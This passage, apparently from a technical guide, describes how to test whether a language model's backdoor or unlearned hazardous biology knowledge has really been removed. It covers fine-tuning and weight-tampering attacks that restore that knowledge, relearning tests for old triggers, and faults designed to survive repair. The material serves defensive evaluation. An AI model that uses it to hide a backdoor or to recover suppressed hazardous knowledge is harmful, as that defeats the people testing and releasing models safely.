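Retraining a copy is a useful check even for a model whose weights will stay private. Che and colleagues made 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology to varying degrees. They attacked each version with five kinds of prompt search and six kinds of tampering with its weights or internal activity. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt search. On 60, it also matched or beat private attacks from the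 UK AI Security Institute that most of the research team had not seen.

Fine-tuning a copy therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unusually clever prompt could achieve. After one unlearning method, the model scored 24% on the biology questions. The best prompt search raised this to 38% and the best tampering attack to 71%, about the same as the untreated model. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. All the versions came from a single Llama model, so the relationship between tampering and prompting results may be weaker for other models. A high score after tampering also doesn't mean a prompt with the same effect exists.

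### Combined results

The tests are more informative together because some results rule out overly favorable explanations of others. In the table, "behaves well" means the model passed every test in step 2.

| Results | Most likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well, no barrier to the original, little corruption left, relearns like the control | The fault is gone and the model is in the original's basin | Accept the repair, within the limits of the tests |
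| Behaves well, but relearns much faster than the control | The repair suppressed the fault without removing it | Train on data that directly contradicts the fault, then repeat the tests |
| Behaves well and relearns like the control, but much of the corruption remains | The remaining change in the weights is probably harmless | Check each layer and search for traces of the fault |
| Behaves well and relearns like the control, but has a barrier to the original | The model has probably found a new solution | Test a wider range of abilities and inputs |
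| Does well on ordinary inputs, but fails counterfactual ones | The model still relies on the fault | Treat the repair as failed, even if little corruption remains |
| Shows little of the fault and relearns slowly, but has lost general ability | The repair damaged the whole model | Start again with a gentler repair |
| Fault measure hardly changed, and retraining hardly raises it | The repair did nothing | Try a different method |
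| Behaves well, but internal traces of the fault remain | The model may still detect the trigger without acting on it | Extend the relearning test |

When the results conflict, which one matters most depends on why the model is being tested. Someone about to release the weights should prioritize the relearning result, because other people will retrain the model. A researcher asking whether the model returned to its original basin should give more weight to the interpolation result. A model can be safe in a new basin, and one that has returned to the original basin can still have a fault that its original data never tested.

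### When there is no original or control

Someone who repairs a downloaded model often has only the weights from before and after the repair. They can still test the model's behaviour, and they can move the repaired weights toward the corrupted ones in a straight line to see where the fault returns. But they can't calculate how much of the corruption remains without the original, uncorrupted weights. They may also have no control model trained without the unwanted data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that retraining a modern language model from scratch without that data would take too much computation, so researchers rely on indirect measures.

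The publisher may have built the model from a public base model. Minder and colleagues found that a base model can be enough to spot a narrow change. On models from two families with planted false facts, their agent did about as well using the base model for comparison as using the chat model they came from. But the base model shouldn't replace the original in step 4, because most of the difference would come from ordinary chat training, and the remaining share would reflect both that training and the fault.

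A tester without a control can partly make up for it by comparing how quickly the restored model learns an old fault and a new one. If the tester knows the old trigger, one copy of the model can relearn it while another copy learns a new trigger of the same kind. If the old trigger works on 90% of inputs after 20 steps, and several new ones take about 200 steps to work at that rate, the model has probably kept something of the old backdoor. For forgotten knowledge, the tester could compare the old facts with facts invented after the model's release. This method assumes that the old and new material is equally hard to learn, which is why the tester needs several new examples.

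Rehearsing the repair on a similar public model that is known to be sound would also help. The tester can plant a comparable fault in that model, apply the same repair and run all six steps, this time with an original to compare against. If the repair fails the rehearsal, there is little reason to trust it on the downloaded model.

None of these checks works well when the tester doesn't know what the fault is. Passing is then evidence only that the model lacks the faults tested for. Hidden faults like those Bakman and colleagues constructed are also a greater concern in this case, because a stranger could have planted one. As a precaution, the tester can train copies of the model for one step and for several steps on different sets of harmless data, then repeat the tests of behaviour. This takes little compute and would catch a fault that such training sets off, but someone could have designed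 the fault to respond to data that the tester didn't try.
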